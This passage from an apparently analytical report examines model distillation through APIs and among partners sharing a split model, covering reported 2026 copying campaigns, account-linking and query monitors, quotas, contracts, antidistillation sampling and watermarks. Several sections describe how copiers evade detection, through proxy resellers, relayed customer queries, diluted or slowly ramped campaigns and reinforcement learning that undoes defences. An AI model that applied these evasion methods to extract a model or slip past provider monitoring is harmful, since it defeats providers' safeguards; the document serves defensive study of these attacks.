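Parties to a split model can start from the layers they already hold instead of from a public model. If A, B and D lack only C's block, they have three-quarters of the joint model's layers and can retrain this incomplete model on the joint model's answers. Both models use the same tokenizer, so the probabilities that D sees can be used directly in the retraining. Secret sharing and sealed hardware remove this head start as long as they work.

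Huang and colleagues trained incomplete language models on the original's answers. When the early layers were missing, the partial weights were no help compared with a student that had none of the original's weights. A real copier would also consider starting from the best public model it could download. No published study appears to compare such a model with a partial copy that lacks a large block when both are trained on the same teacher's answers. The retraining experiment in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* doesn't fill this gap, because its labels came from a public dataset, not the original's answers.

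If A acts alone, with only layers 1 to 8, a strong public model may be the better student, because all of its layers already work together. The partners could test this on a small version of their model by training both students on the same answers and comparing their scores. The best student would be an earlier version of the complete joint model, if the partners had published one or a party had kept one.

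### When a student can replace the shared model

The choice of test determines whether a copy is good enough to count in Long and colleagues' excludability ratio. If a copy may score up to one point below the original, the larger student's copy of Cohere's model counted as a full substitute when searching familiar web passages, where it slightly outscored the original. On the 17 other tasks it was 5.7 points behind, so it didn't count.

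Distillation is therefore most dangerous to the partnership when a copier wants one well-defined service. A partner that needed a model for summarising medical records could write thousands of suitable prompts, check the answers and use them to train a public model that was already good at similar work. The substitute could plausibly cost a few thousand dollars, and the partner's customers might never ask the questions it answered less well than the original.

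Matching the joint model on everything is much harder. If the copier needed two trillion tokens of answers, the answers would cost $20 million at $10 per million tokens. Training a student of the same size on as many tokens as the original would take about as much computation, so copying would save no computation. A student half the size that needed a fifth of the tokens would use a tenth of the computation, for a ratio of about 0.1 before paying for the answers. Nobody has shown that such a student could match a leading model.

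Public models make copying cheaper because someone else has already paid for their pre-training. If the best public model is nearly as good as the joint model, a copier has little to gain, as the *DistillGuard* student illustrates. If the joint model is far ahead in every area, a few thousand traces are unlikely to close the gap. A to D are most at risk if their model's lead consists of particular skills that a public model is large enough to learn but hasn't been taught.

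A copy trained on the joint model's answers is a poor choice for someone who needs to know exactly how that model will respond. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* identified basic limits that prevent such a copy from reproducing all of the original's mistakes.

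## Can copying through an API be detected and rationed?

Distilling a model requires collecting thousands or even millions of its answers. The operator can look for customers who collect this many, and can limit how many each customer gets. Allegations that AI companies and US agencies published in 2026 show what detection can achieve and how copiers evade it.

### The campaigns Anthropic reported

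Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude models. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which an employee sending 50 requests a day would reach in two weeks.

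In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The totals it gave for five of them add up to about 190 million exchanges.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts mentioned | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak | Up to 860 a day at the peak |
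| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | About 6 a day in that operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Unknown |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation | Unclear |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 a day |

These totals are not directly comparable because they cover periods of different lengths. Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek made more exchanges per day, about 860,000 compared with about 250,000 for Moonshot. The February report doesn't state its period. The rise from 16 million to 190 million may therefore reflect longer observation or better detection as well as more copying.

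Alibaba conducted its 151 million exchanges through an initial pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, then a second pool after Anthropic banned the first. When the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, 3,500 accounts were active. If those all belonged to the second pool, the average was about 18,000 exchanges per account. Dividing the total by 3,500 gives a misleading average of about 43,000 because it leaves out accounts that weren't active at the peak.

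The totals also mix different activities. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' questions to Claude, returned Claude's answers and saved exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Several of the companies also recovered reasoning that is hidden from Claude's users.

### The US government's advisory and the replies

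In April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused mostly China-based actors of copying American models through proxy accounts, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the advisory the government's most detailed public account so far.

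The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) of distilling American models. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and believe the Chinese government probably knew about it. The companies allegedly reached the models both directly and through cloud providers and resellers, shared premium subscriptions among teams, and used software that switched routes when a provider blocked one.

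Some of the details don't support such a strong conclusion. The list of models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. The original R1 therefore could not have learned from GPT-5, though later versions of DeepSeek's models could have. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had already published.

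The agencies recommend that American companies monitor for unusual prompts, accounts and networks, subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, and share information with other AI providers, cloud platforms and resellers. The agencies' warning signs include a new account that immediately uses its full allowance, usage out of proportion to the subscription, and traffic as heavy as a large company's.

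Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. A US official quoted by Reuters in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* said Chinese officials defended distillation at a July meeting with the US Commerce Department. They reportedly called it standard practice and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no specific commitments. By September, China was threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models, as Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

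### How much distillation explains

Anthropic argues that the Chinese companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It has a commercial interest in this claim and uses it to defend the export controls it supports on advanced chips. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of this benefit as the central question and points out that prominent early research on reasoning models also built on Google's Gemini.

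Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents. It found that Chinese companies now routinely use American models' answers, often to train smaller models for particular tasks. It also concluded that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

The reported volumes are large enough that the answers could have greatly improved particular skills in an existing model. Alibaba's alleged total is nearly 190 times the 800,000 answers used to train DeepSeek's smaller R1 models. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, that total would be about 300 billion tokens, or 15 per cent of what Meta used to train Llama 2 in 2023, so Alibaba would still have had to pre-train its model on other data.

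A direct test would be to train the same model with and without Claude's answers. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but its September report gives no figures. Only the accused companies could repeat the comparison with their own models and data.

### How providers recognise a campaign

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) defines monitoring as a function that scores a set of queries and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more copiers but also wrongly flags more customers. Providers combine several kinds of evidence to ease this trade-off.

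One kind of evidence is links between accounts, such as shared payment methods, internet addresses or technical details in the requests. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. It traced some of the accounts to specific researchers, and matched technical data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff.

Repeated prompts can connect accounts that have nothing else in common. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added the same instruction to each request. One request for careful data analysis is ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts suggest somebody is building a training set.

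The volume and timing of requests can also suggest copying. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers would be unlikely to switch so quickly and all at once.

If a copier divides its questions among several providers, each sees only part of the campaign, so providers also share signals. Anthropic used other companies' observations in some of its attributions, and OpenAI shares technical indicators with other providers, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* reports that in April the White House was also planning to share information with companies. But if one provider wrongly identifies a customer as a copier, sharing that signal could spread the mistake to the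 others.

### Resellers and bought conversations

Proxy services make account links and request volume less useful for detecting copying because they carry many customers' traffic. One service in Anthropic's February report ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of about six per account per day, which is fewer than many genuine users make. These requests would also look natural because they came from real customers.

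A copier can also buy other people's conversations with the model. Anthropic says SenseTime's training data included Claude conversations from data vendors, which had obtained them from intermediaries such as applications and routing services. It also says MiniMax ran a proxy service through a company with no visible connection to MiniMax, apparently to harvest such conversations. Here the requests come from ordinary users, and the copying happens afterwards, on computers the provider cannot monitor.

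Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store their conversations. These agreements protect confidential work but leave less evidence for an investigation. In a separate case in the September report, a platform for biology researchers used a zero-data-retention service to hide its users' questions.

### What happened after October

In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), Anthropic cited early evidence that new methods had reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic's measure more precisely, as a 10- to 100-fold fall in the reasoning tokens distillers extracted.

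The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic controls how reasoning moves between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and restricts repeat offenders through bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and significant revenue.

The reported fall concerns only hidden reasoning, and copying as a whole may have fallen by less, because a student model can also learn from ordinary answers. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and a copier may move to another provider. IBTimes UK describes reports from anonymous sources that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its controls. Nobody has published logs or training data that would confirm this.

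*Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September, describes a campaign that began in early July and that OpenAI had disrupted. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI found related activity across more than 15,000 users and linked a core group to Moonshot. Asianet Newsable reports that by 20 November, when OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, the company was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

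Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent, but even a rate this low can produce more false alarms than correct ones when copying is rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from a copier, and a classifier catches all of these but also flags 0.1 per cent of honest requests. Out of 10 million requests, it would flag 1,000 from copiers and about 10,000 from honest customers. A provider therefore needs more evidence than a single alarm before it bans anyone.

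Anthropic publishes figures on mistaken bans in its *Transparency Hub*, but they cover every kind of violation. From January to June 2026, the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. More than a tenth of the appeals succeeded, but the error rate for all bans may differ because customers choose whether to appeal.

### A test on real conversations

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examined what a provider can learn from questions alone when it has no other way to link accounts. Khilar added 50 accounts to real conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. Together, the accounts sent about 1,640 questions a week, and each was as active as a typical honest account.

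The most robust monitor turns each question into numbers that represent its topic. It then compares each account's topics with the previous month's traffic and looks for a group of accounts that differ from it in the same direction. It raises an alarm if the group stands out more than almost any honest group did in earlier weeks. A copier can add ordinary questions to shrink each account's difference, say from (4, 0) to (2, 0), but this doesn't change the direction.

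Khilar fixed the design before testing it on 17 new weeks:

| Activity | Alarms from the most robust monitor |
|---|---|
| No copying | 1.9% of weeks |
| Questions from a mathematics dataset | 100% |
| The same, with half the questions replaced by ordinary ones | 57% |
| A campaign designed to be as hard to detect as possible | 4% |
| Copying that increased slowly while the monitor was learning what was normal | 32% |
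| An honest team running a mathematics test from ten accounts | 100% |

The last row shows that the monitor detects coordinated questions on a topic, whatever their purpose. A company comparing AI models before buying one could look exactly like a party copying the model.

The copying accounts also made up at least 14 per cent of all accounts in these tests. When they made up 2.5 per cent or less, Khilar found no monitor that detected them usefully with few false alarms. Alibaba's few thousand accounts were presumably a much smaller fraction of Anthropic's customers, although their fixed prompt and high volume gave Anthropic other ways to find them.

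Evading the monitors reduced how much some student models learned. A small model that was poor at mathematics gained 10.4 percentage points on a test after learning from 3,000 dataset questions, but at most 4.4 points from campaigns that evaded every monitor. A more capable student gained 9.8 points from 100 questions and nothing further from 900, and it did just as well when the questions looked natural. Hiding may therefore barely reduce the gains for a copier whose student already has most of the skill. These results come from one researcher's preprint and very small students, so the percentages may not carry over to large models.

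### Can monitoring provably prevent extraction?

Khilar also proves limits on any monitor of this kind. Suppose that in one week out of ten an honest group asks exactly the same kinds of questions as a campaign, and that the provider accepts false alarms in 1 per cent of weeks. A monitor that detected the campaign more than 10 per cent of the time would flag the honest group just as often, and would exceed the permitted false-alarm rate. In general, if such a group appears with probability π and the permitted false-alarm rate is α, the chance of detection is at most α/π.

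This could make relays like Moonshot's undetectable from the questions alone. If relayed questions have the same statistical pattern as other customers' questions, more computing power or a better classifier won't distinguish them. But Khilar did not test relays, and real ones may leave traces, such as unrelated conversations mixed together in one account.

If copying differs even slightly from normal use, the provider can detect it by watching for long enough, but the copier may have enough answers long before then. Detection takes about ln(1/α)/D weeks on average, where α is the false-alarm rate and D measures how much the monitor's weekly scores differ with and without copying. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, detection takes about five weeks if D is 1 and about 46 weeks if D is 0.1.

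*OML* (2024), which proposes a way to distribute models while their owners keep control, proves that no such scheme is perfectly secure against a copier with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted queries. It also derives a cap on N, the number of permitted answers:

N < c(d + log(1/δ))/ε²

Here d measures the model's complexity, ε is the error allowed in a copy, δ is a probability of failure and c is a constant. For a given model, halving the copy's error takes about four times as many answers. A quota that prevents an accurate copy may therefore still permit a rough one.

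The formula can show that a quota is too high, but not that it is low enough. It assumes the examples are drawn at random, but a real copier can choose informative questions and start from a capable public model. For a language model, d could be in the billions, which would put the cap far above the few thousand answers that can teach a student one skill. *QUEEN* (2024) calculates a similar maximum for sensitive questions that a provider answers honestly, but that maximum also depends on estimating how much the copier can learn from each answer.

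Khilar suggests a more active test. The provider slows a suspicious group of accounts at randomly chosen times and checks whether their work moves to other accounts. In simulations, the test caught every campaign that reassigned its work, but it also flagged an honest team with backup accounts 82 to 98 per cent of the time. With weekly changes, it took three months.

### A partner that is allowed to ask

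Unlike a company with fraudulent accounts, Institution A is allowed to use the joint model openly. If 10,000 staff each send 50 requests a day, A makes 45 million requests in 90 days, nearly three times Anthropic's February total, so volume alone can't show that A is copying. Links between accounts and similar prompts can't show it either, because the accounts all belong to A and many of its staff do similar work.

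The other partners do know which accounts to watch, which helps them detect extra questions. Khilar shows that when the monitor knows the accounts and their normal behaviour, a copier can add only about √(2p(1 − p)n ln(1/α)) useful questions without being detected. Here n is the total number of questions, p is the fraction that would normally concern the skill being copied, and α is the false-alarm rate. If p and α are both 1 per cent, institution A could add only about 2,000 questions in 90 days.

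However, A's staff would ask 450,000 questions about that skill in their normal work. A could save the answers and train a student model on them without asking any extra questions. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) points out that query detectors can't observe how a customer uses the answers or what model the customer trains.

In the split model, A could also save the other partners' conversations, because the text of every question and answer passes through A's word table. Secret sharing or sealed hardware can hide those conversations from A, but A would still have the answers the model gives to its own staff.

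### Quotas, logs and approval

A quota low enough to prevent distillation would make the model almost useless to a large partner. If A were allowed only 100,000 requests in 90 days, each employee could send one every nine days. Yet A would still get ten times as many answers as there were mathematics problems (10,000) in the earlier distillation example.

Quotas offer better protection against someone trying to replace the whole model. At 1,000 tokens per answer, A's 45 million requests would produce 45 billion tokens in 90 days. Collecting two trillion tokens at that rate would take about 11 years. The partners could set a limit just above A's genuine needs, and count tokens rather than requests so that A can't get around the limit by asking for thousands of answers in one prompt.

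Joint logs would let the partners check those limits. In a split model, each institution can count the tokens that pass through its own layers. Under MPC, every institution has to take part in each calculation, so each can count tokens too. In sealed hardware, the attested program could keep the count. A log that also contained the conversations would be much better evidence, but it would expose A's confidential work and give the other partners a training set. The partners could encrypt the text and divide the key so that three of the four institutions would have to agree to open selected entries after an alarm.

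Bulk jobs need closer control than manual use by staff, because a program can send well-chosen questions much faster than people can. The partners could require approval for any automated job above, say, 10,000 answers. A would state the job's purpose, the questions it planned to send and how long it would keep the answers. This would reduce false alarms, since the partners would know about a legitimate evaluation before it triggered the monitor. A could split a large job among its staff's accounts to avoid approval, so the partners should use the logs to count similar requests across the whole institution.

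### Contract terms on training

Published terms for ordinary customers are only a starting point for a partnership contract. OpenAI's Services Agreement forbids customers, with some exceptions, from using its outputs to develop competing models, according to IBTimes UK. Anthropic also prohibits using Claude to develop competing models, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). Anthropic first planned to enforce this on its Fable 5 model with limits that users couldn't see, but later apologized for making them invisible (Willison, 2026).

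A ban on competing models would still let A to D train models for their own use. If A trained a student to summarise its own medical records, the student wouldn't compete with anyone in the market, but A could stop paying for the joint model. The contract would have to cover training any model on the joint model's answers, including models for internal use. It could allow named exceptions, such as small classifiers that the other partners have approved. It should also limit how long A may keep answers, and apply the same rules to contractors, so that A can't pass its logs to another company for training.

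Audits can help enforce these terms. Inspectors could compare A's training data with the joint logs and check which datasets its large training runs used. But they would have trouble finding a small run on rented machines, and copying one skill may require no more than that.

Penalties work better against A than against an anonymous account holder, because A has a known address, assets and a stake in the project. If the courts would enforce the contract, the partners could add the expected penalty to the cost of copying in the excludability ratio. Suppose a useful copy costs 1 per cent as much as the original training run, the penalty is 50 per cent of the run's cost and the chance of proving a breach is one in five. The expected cost of copying is then 11 per cent of the run's cost, which raises the ratio from 0.01 to 0.11. Excluding A from the joint model would add little to the penalty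 if A's copy already did everything A needed.

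## Can answers be made harder to train on without harming users?

Monitoring and quotas don't change the answers, so institution A can train a student model on every answer its staff get from the joint model. Antidistillation methods aim to change the answers so that they are still useful to readers but of little use for training a student model. This might be possible because people and models learn from text differently. A person reads a worked solution for its argument, while training makes a student model more likely to produce every word of the solution, including words that don't matter to the argument. Most of these methods alter the reasoning trace and aim to keep the final answer correct.

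### Choosing words that harm a student

A language model normally picks each word at random, according to the probabilities it has assigned. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed shifting those probabilities towards words that would harm a student model trained on them. The defender doesn't know which model a copier will train, so it uses a stand-in called the proxy student.

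The defender prepares the proxy once. It measures the proxy's loss on a task it wants to protect, such as a set of mathematics problems, and calculates the gradient. It then makes a second copy of the proxy and moves the copy's weights a small distance ε in the direction that increases the loss fastest, which makes the copy slightly worse at the task.

For each token of an answer, both copies calculate their probabilities for every possible next token. The method compares them:

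Δ = (ln p_worse − ln p_proxy) / ε

If the worse copy gives a token a higher probability than the original proxy does, Δ is positive, and training on that token would tend to make a student worse. The teacher then samples its next token with probability proportional to p^(1/τ) × e^(λΔ), where p is the teacher's own probability for the token, τ is the temperature, and λ, which the defender chooses, sets how strongly Δ affects the choice.

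Suppose the teacher has written "To find the total, we" and is choosing among three words, with ε = 0.01 and τ = 1:

| | add | list | guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Proxy's probability | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Worse copy's probability | 0.490 | 0.303 | 0.207 |
| Δ | −2.02 | +1.00 | +3.44 |
| Teacher's new probability, λ = 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Teacher's new probability, λ = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

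At the weaker setting, "add" is still the most likely word, but at the stronger one, the word to which the teacher gave the lowest probability becomes the most likely, and the reader gets a worse explanation.

Savani and colleagues protected a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, using a Qwen model as the proxy and Llama 3.2 3B as the student. The protection worked even though the proxy and the student came from different model families. In one test, the teacher still solved 70 per cent of problems, while training on its traces left the student worse than before. Making the teacher's word choices more random had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20 per cent.

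### Training the protection into the teacher

Antidistillation sampling has to run two proxy models for every token. Two other methods avoid this by training the teacher in advance. One of them, DOGe (Defensive Output Generation), from 2025, retrains the teacher's last layer so that the teacher stays accurate but its word choices move away from a proxy student's.

*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the other method, conflict-aware logit adapters (CALA). It leaves the teacher's weights unchanged and adds an adapter that adjusts the score of each token. One training goal moves the scores towards those of a deliberately worsened proxy, and another keeps them close to the teacher's original scores. Because these goals often conflict, the method recalculates the weight of the protective goal at every step as max(0,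 κ − a), where a measures how far the quality-preserving update already moves in the protective direction and κ is the required minimum. If κ is 0.5, the weight is 0.2 when a is 0.3, but 0.8 when the quality-preserving update moves in the opposite direction and a is −0.3. The operator can strengthen or weaken the finished adapter's effect without retraining it.

Dao and colleagues compared all three methods on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, with the same DeepSeek teacher that Savani and colleagues used. The student, Llama 3.2 3B, scored 43.5 per cent before distillation. Another language model rated the fluency of the teacher's text from 1 to 100. The figures are averages of three runs, except for DOGe's.

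| Protection | Teacher's accuracy (%) | Student's accuracy (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 57.5 | 97 |
| Antidistillation sampling, weak | 89.2 | 60.5 | 96 |
| CALA, weak | 89.4 | 56.1 | 98 |
| DOGe, usable versions | 82.9–86.9 | 55.0–57.0 | Not given |
| Antidistillation sampling, medium | 79.1 | 50.8 | 65 |
| CALA, medium | 79.9 | 47.7 | 88 |
| Antidistillation sampling, strong | 66.3 | 40.4 | 37 |
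| CALA, strong | 68.2 | 39.2 | 79 |

At the weak settings, users lost nothing, but the students learned about as much as they did from an unprotected teacher. When the whole benefit of distillation was cancelled, the teacher lost more than 20 points. CALA's traces are much easier to read than those from antidistillation sampling, but at the medium setting users still lost about as many points of accuracy as the student did. DOGe did worse, since it lowered the student's score by at most a few points and some training runs reduced the teacher to about 31 per cent.

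Users are harmed by flawed reasoning as well as by wrong answers. Dao and colleagues checked 50 traces from each of the two better methods at the medium setting, without knowing which method had produced each trace. They found a mistake or a gap in 14 of the CALA traces and 19 of the other method's, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of these traces ended in the right answer, so a user who checked only the answer wouldn't notice the flaw.

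The protection was also weaker against a better student. When the student was Qwen2.5-3B, turning CALA from weak to strong reduced the student's score from 78.6 to 67.7 per cent and the teacher's from 89.7 to 65.1, so the copier ended up with a better model than the users had. A copier can also discard the fifth of the traces to which its own model assigns the lowest probability. With CALA at its strong setting, this raised the Llama student's score from 34 to 45 per cent in a single run, slightly above where it had started.

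CALA at least adds little delay. A batch of answers took 26 seconds without protection, 32 with CALA and 89 with antidistillation sampling, which also needed nearly twice the memory. The proxy models account for only part of antidistillation sampling's delay. Judging by the reported speeds, its answers were also about twice as long.

### Editing the reasoning afterwards

A provider can edit the reasoning trace after the teacher has finished, which leaves the final answer intact. The most common edit is to hide the trace or show only a summary. Users then lose most of the reasoning, which might have revealed a mistake. Apart from making copying harder, a summary is less likely to expose a password or other secret that appears in the full trace.

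In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the content of the reasoning and change only its form. Their method, PART, first removes remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait". These carry little information but have a large effect on training, because the student model gives them a low probability, and a training step changes a word's score most when that probability is low.

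PART then moves each intermediate conclusion before the steps that lead to it. People are used to this order from mathematics, where a lemma comes before its proof. A student model that imitates this order has to state each result before working it out, which language models do badly. A rewriting model with 1.5 billion parameters can make both changes using about 4 per cent of the computation DeepSeek-R1 needs to write the trace.

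Ding and colleagues tested five Qwen student models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and science. Training on rewritten traces lowered their average scores by 6 to 11 points compared with training on the originals. The largest student's score fell from 69.8 to 63.7. Adding more rewritten traces didn't make up for the loss. Most of the 31 survey respondents judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals and clearly more informative than summaries. The survey asked how informative the traces were, but a reader might also want to see where the model hesitated, and PART deletes those hesitations.

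*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) describes TARS, a method that deletes whole sentences from a model's reasoning. When a transformer writes a word, it draws more heavily on some parts of the earlier text than on others. TARS looks for the sentences that later reasoning draws on most and removes up to a set number of them. It starts with those that express doubt, make a plan or check earlier work, because they guide the reasoning without adding facts or calculations.

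The students were Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen 3 1.7B. TARS reduced what several of them learned about mathematics, but it had no effect on scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. It also had little effect on how the smaller Llama model did on the harder mathematics problems, possibly because that model had learned little from the original traces.

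The teacher's accuracy stayed at 88.9 per cent on GSM8K and 54.7 per cent on MATH at every setting, but only because TARS never changes the final answer. The explanations got much worse. On MATH, a language model rated the original traces 4.6 out of 5, those with up to five deletions 4.3, and those with up to 30 deletions 2.6. GSM8K traces are shorter, and ten deletions lowered their rating from 4.9 to 3.1. This would seriously harm users who have to check the answer, though not those who want only the answer.

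### When the copier trains further

All of these studies tested the student immediately after distillation. A serious copier would probably continue with reinforcement learning, rewarding the student for each problem it solves. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) examines whether the protection survives this second stage.

They first compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same questions, using eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in seven cases. The exception was a Qwen mathematics model with a habit of writing computer code and inventing its output. Reinforcement learning strengthened this habit, while distillation replaced it with the teacher's way of working. The researchers could afford to test both methods in sequence only on the five smallest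 models. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on three mathematics tests:

| Student | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |

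Distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked best for every model, though for the Qwen models it was only slightly better than reinforcement learning alone. Javaheri and colleagues explain the benefit by measuring how often a model solves a problem at least once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only solutions that the student sometimes finds on its own. Distillation gives the student a wider range of solutions, including some it would almost never have found, and reinforcement learning then makes the successful ones more reliable. A flawed trace can therefore help a copier if it leads the student to an occasional correct solution.

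The researchers then tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 per cent in relative terms. A 10 per cent cut, for example, would take a teacher from 80 to 72 per cent. They ran the main test on Qwen2.5-0.5B and repeated the two lower strengths on Llama 3.2 3B. The scores differ from those in the previous comparison because some of the settings are different.

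| Traces used for distillation | Qwen before reinforcement learning | Qwen after | Llama before reinforcement learning | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Unaltered | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Teacher 10% worse | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Teacher 30% worse | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Teacher 86% worse | 13.1 | 34.3 | Not tested | Not tested |

After distillation, the two lower levels had reduced the Qwen student's score by 3 and 7 points, but reinforcement learning then closed the gap completely. Only the highest level still harmed the student, and at that level the teacher was useless to everyone.

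But the Qwen result is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. After reinforcement learning, the student that had learned from unaltered traces was only 0.3 points ahead of one that had never seen the teacher, so there was almost no benefit for the defence to prevent. The Llama student gained 3.6 points from distillation, and in that case the defence worked. Students trained on altered traces finished below the one that had used no traces. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that the method can sometimes work, though they suggest that these students may just have had a worse teacher. Either way, users would have had to accept a teacher at least 10 per cent worse.

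The study also found that a student model could still learn from summaries if reinforcement learning followed. The researchers conclude that any answer containing roughly the same information as the full reasoning will help a copier in this way. They didn't test PART, but their argument applies directly to it because PART is designed to preserve information. A provider could remove the information instead, but then a mathematician who asks for a proof would get one with steps missing.

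These results come from tests of small students on mathematical problems. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt, which is easy for a sum but hard for a summary of a medical record. Altered answers might do more lasting damage to a student learning tasks that are hard to score, but the study doesn't test this. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computing power, so a defence that forces the copier to do more of it raises the excludability ratio somewhat, even if the student eventually recovers.

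### Defending against many requests at once

Javaheri and colleagues recommend a batch-level defence, which judges related requests together, because a single request for a proof looks the same whether it comes from a researcher or a copier. The monitor that Khilar tested on real conversations works this way, and it had trouble when copying accounts were a small share of all accounts. Providers' existing systems probably recognise most copying campaigns only afterwards, and Javaheri and colleagues offer no design for stopping one as it happens. They argue that a working defence would also help against other abuses that take many requests, such as using the model to grade a rival's answers during training.

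One proposal, a 2026 method that Hartman and colleagues describe, links the random choices used to answer similar questions from different accounts. No single answer gets worse, but a copier who asks the same question through 100 accounts gets less varied answers than it otherwise would. The method wouldn't hinder a partner like institution A, which can ask 100 different questions.

Providers can also refuse requests in a particular field. Anthropic's Fable 5 model doesn't answer cybersecurity questions, which reportedly stopped a rival company from using it to improve its own model's cybersecurity skills. The four institutions could similarly refuse requests on any subject that none of them needs.

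### Watermarks and fingerprints

Partners who can't prevent copying may still be able to prove it. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. In a common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half differently at each position in the text, and the model slightly favours words from one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. A student model trained on enough of this text may pick up the same bias.

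Suppose a suspected student chooses favoured words 52 per cent of the time instead of the 50 per cent expected by chance. In a sample of 10,000 words, that means 5,200 favoured words instead of about 5,000. The standard deviation is 50, so the count is four standard deviations above the expected number, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests. If further training halves the preference to 51 per cent, the count in a sample of the same size would be only two standard deviations above the expected number, which would happen by chance about once in 44 tests. The partners would then need 40,000 words to reach the original confidence.

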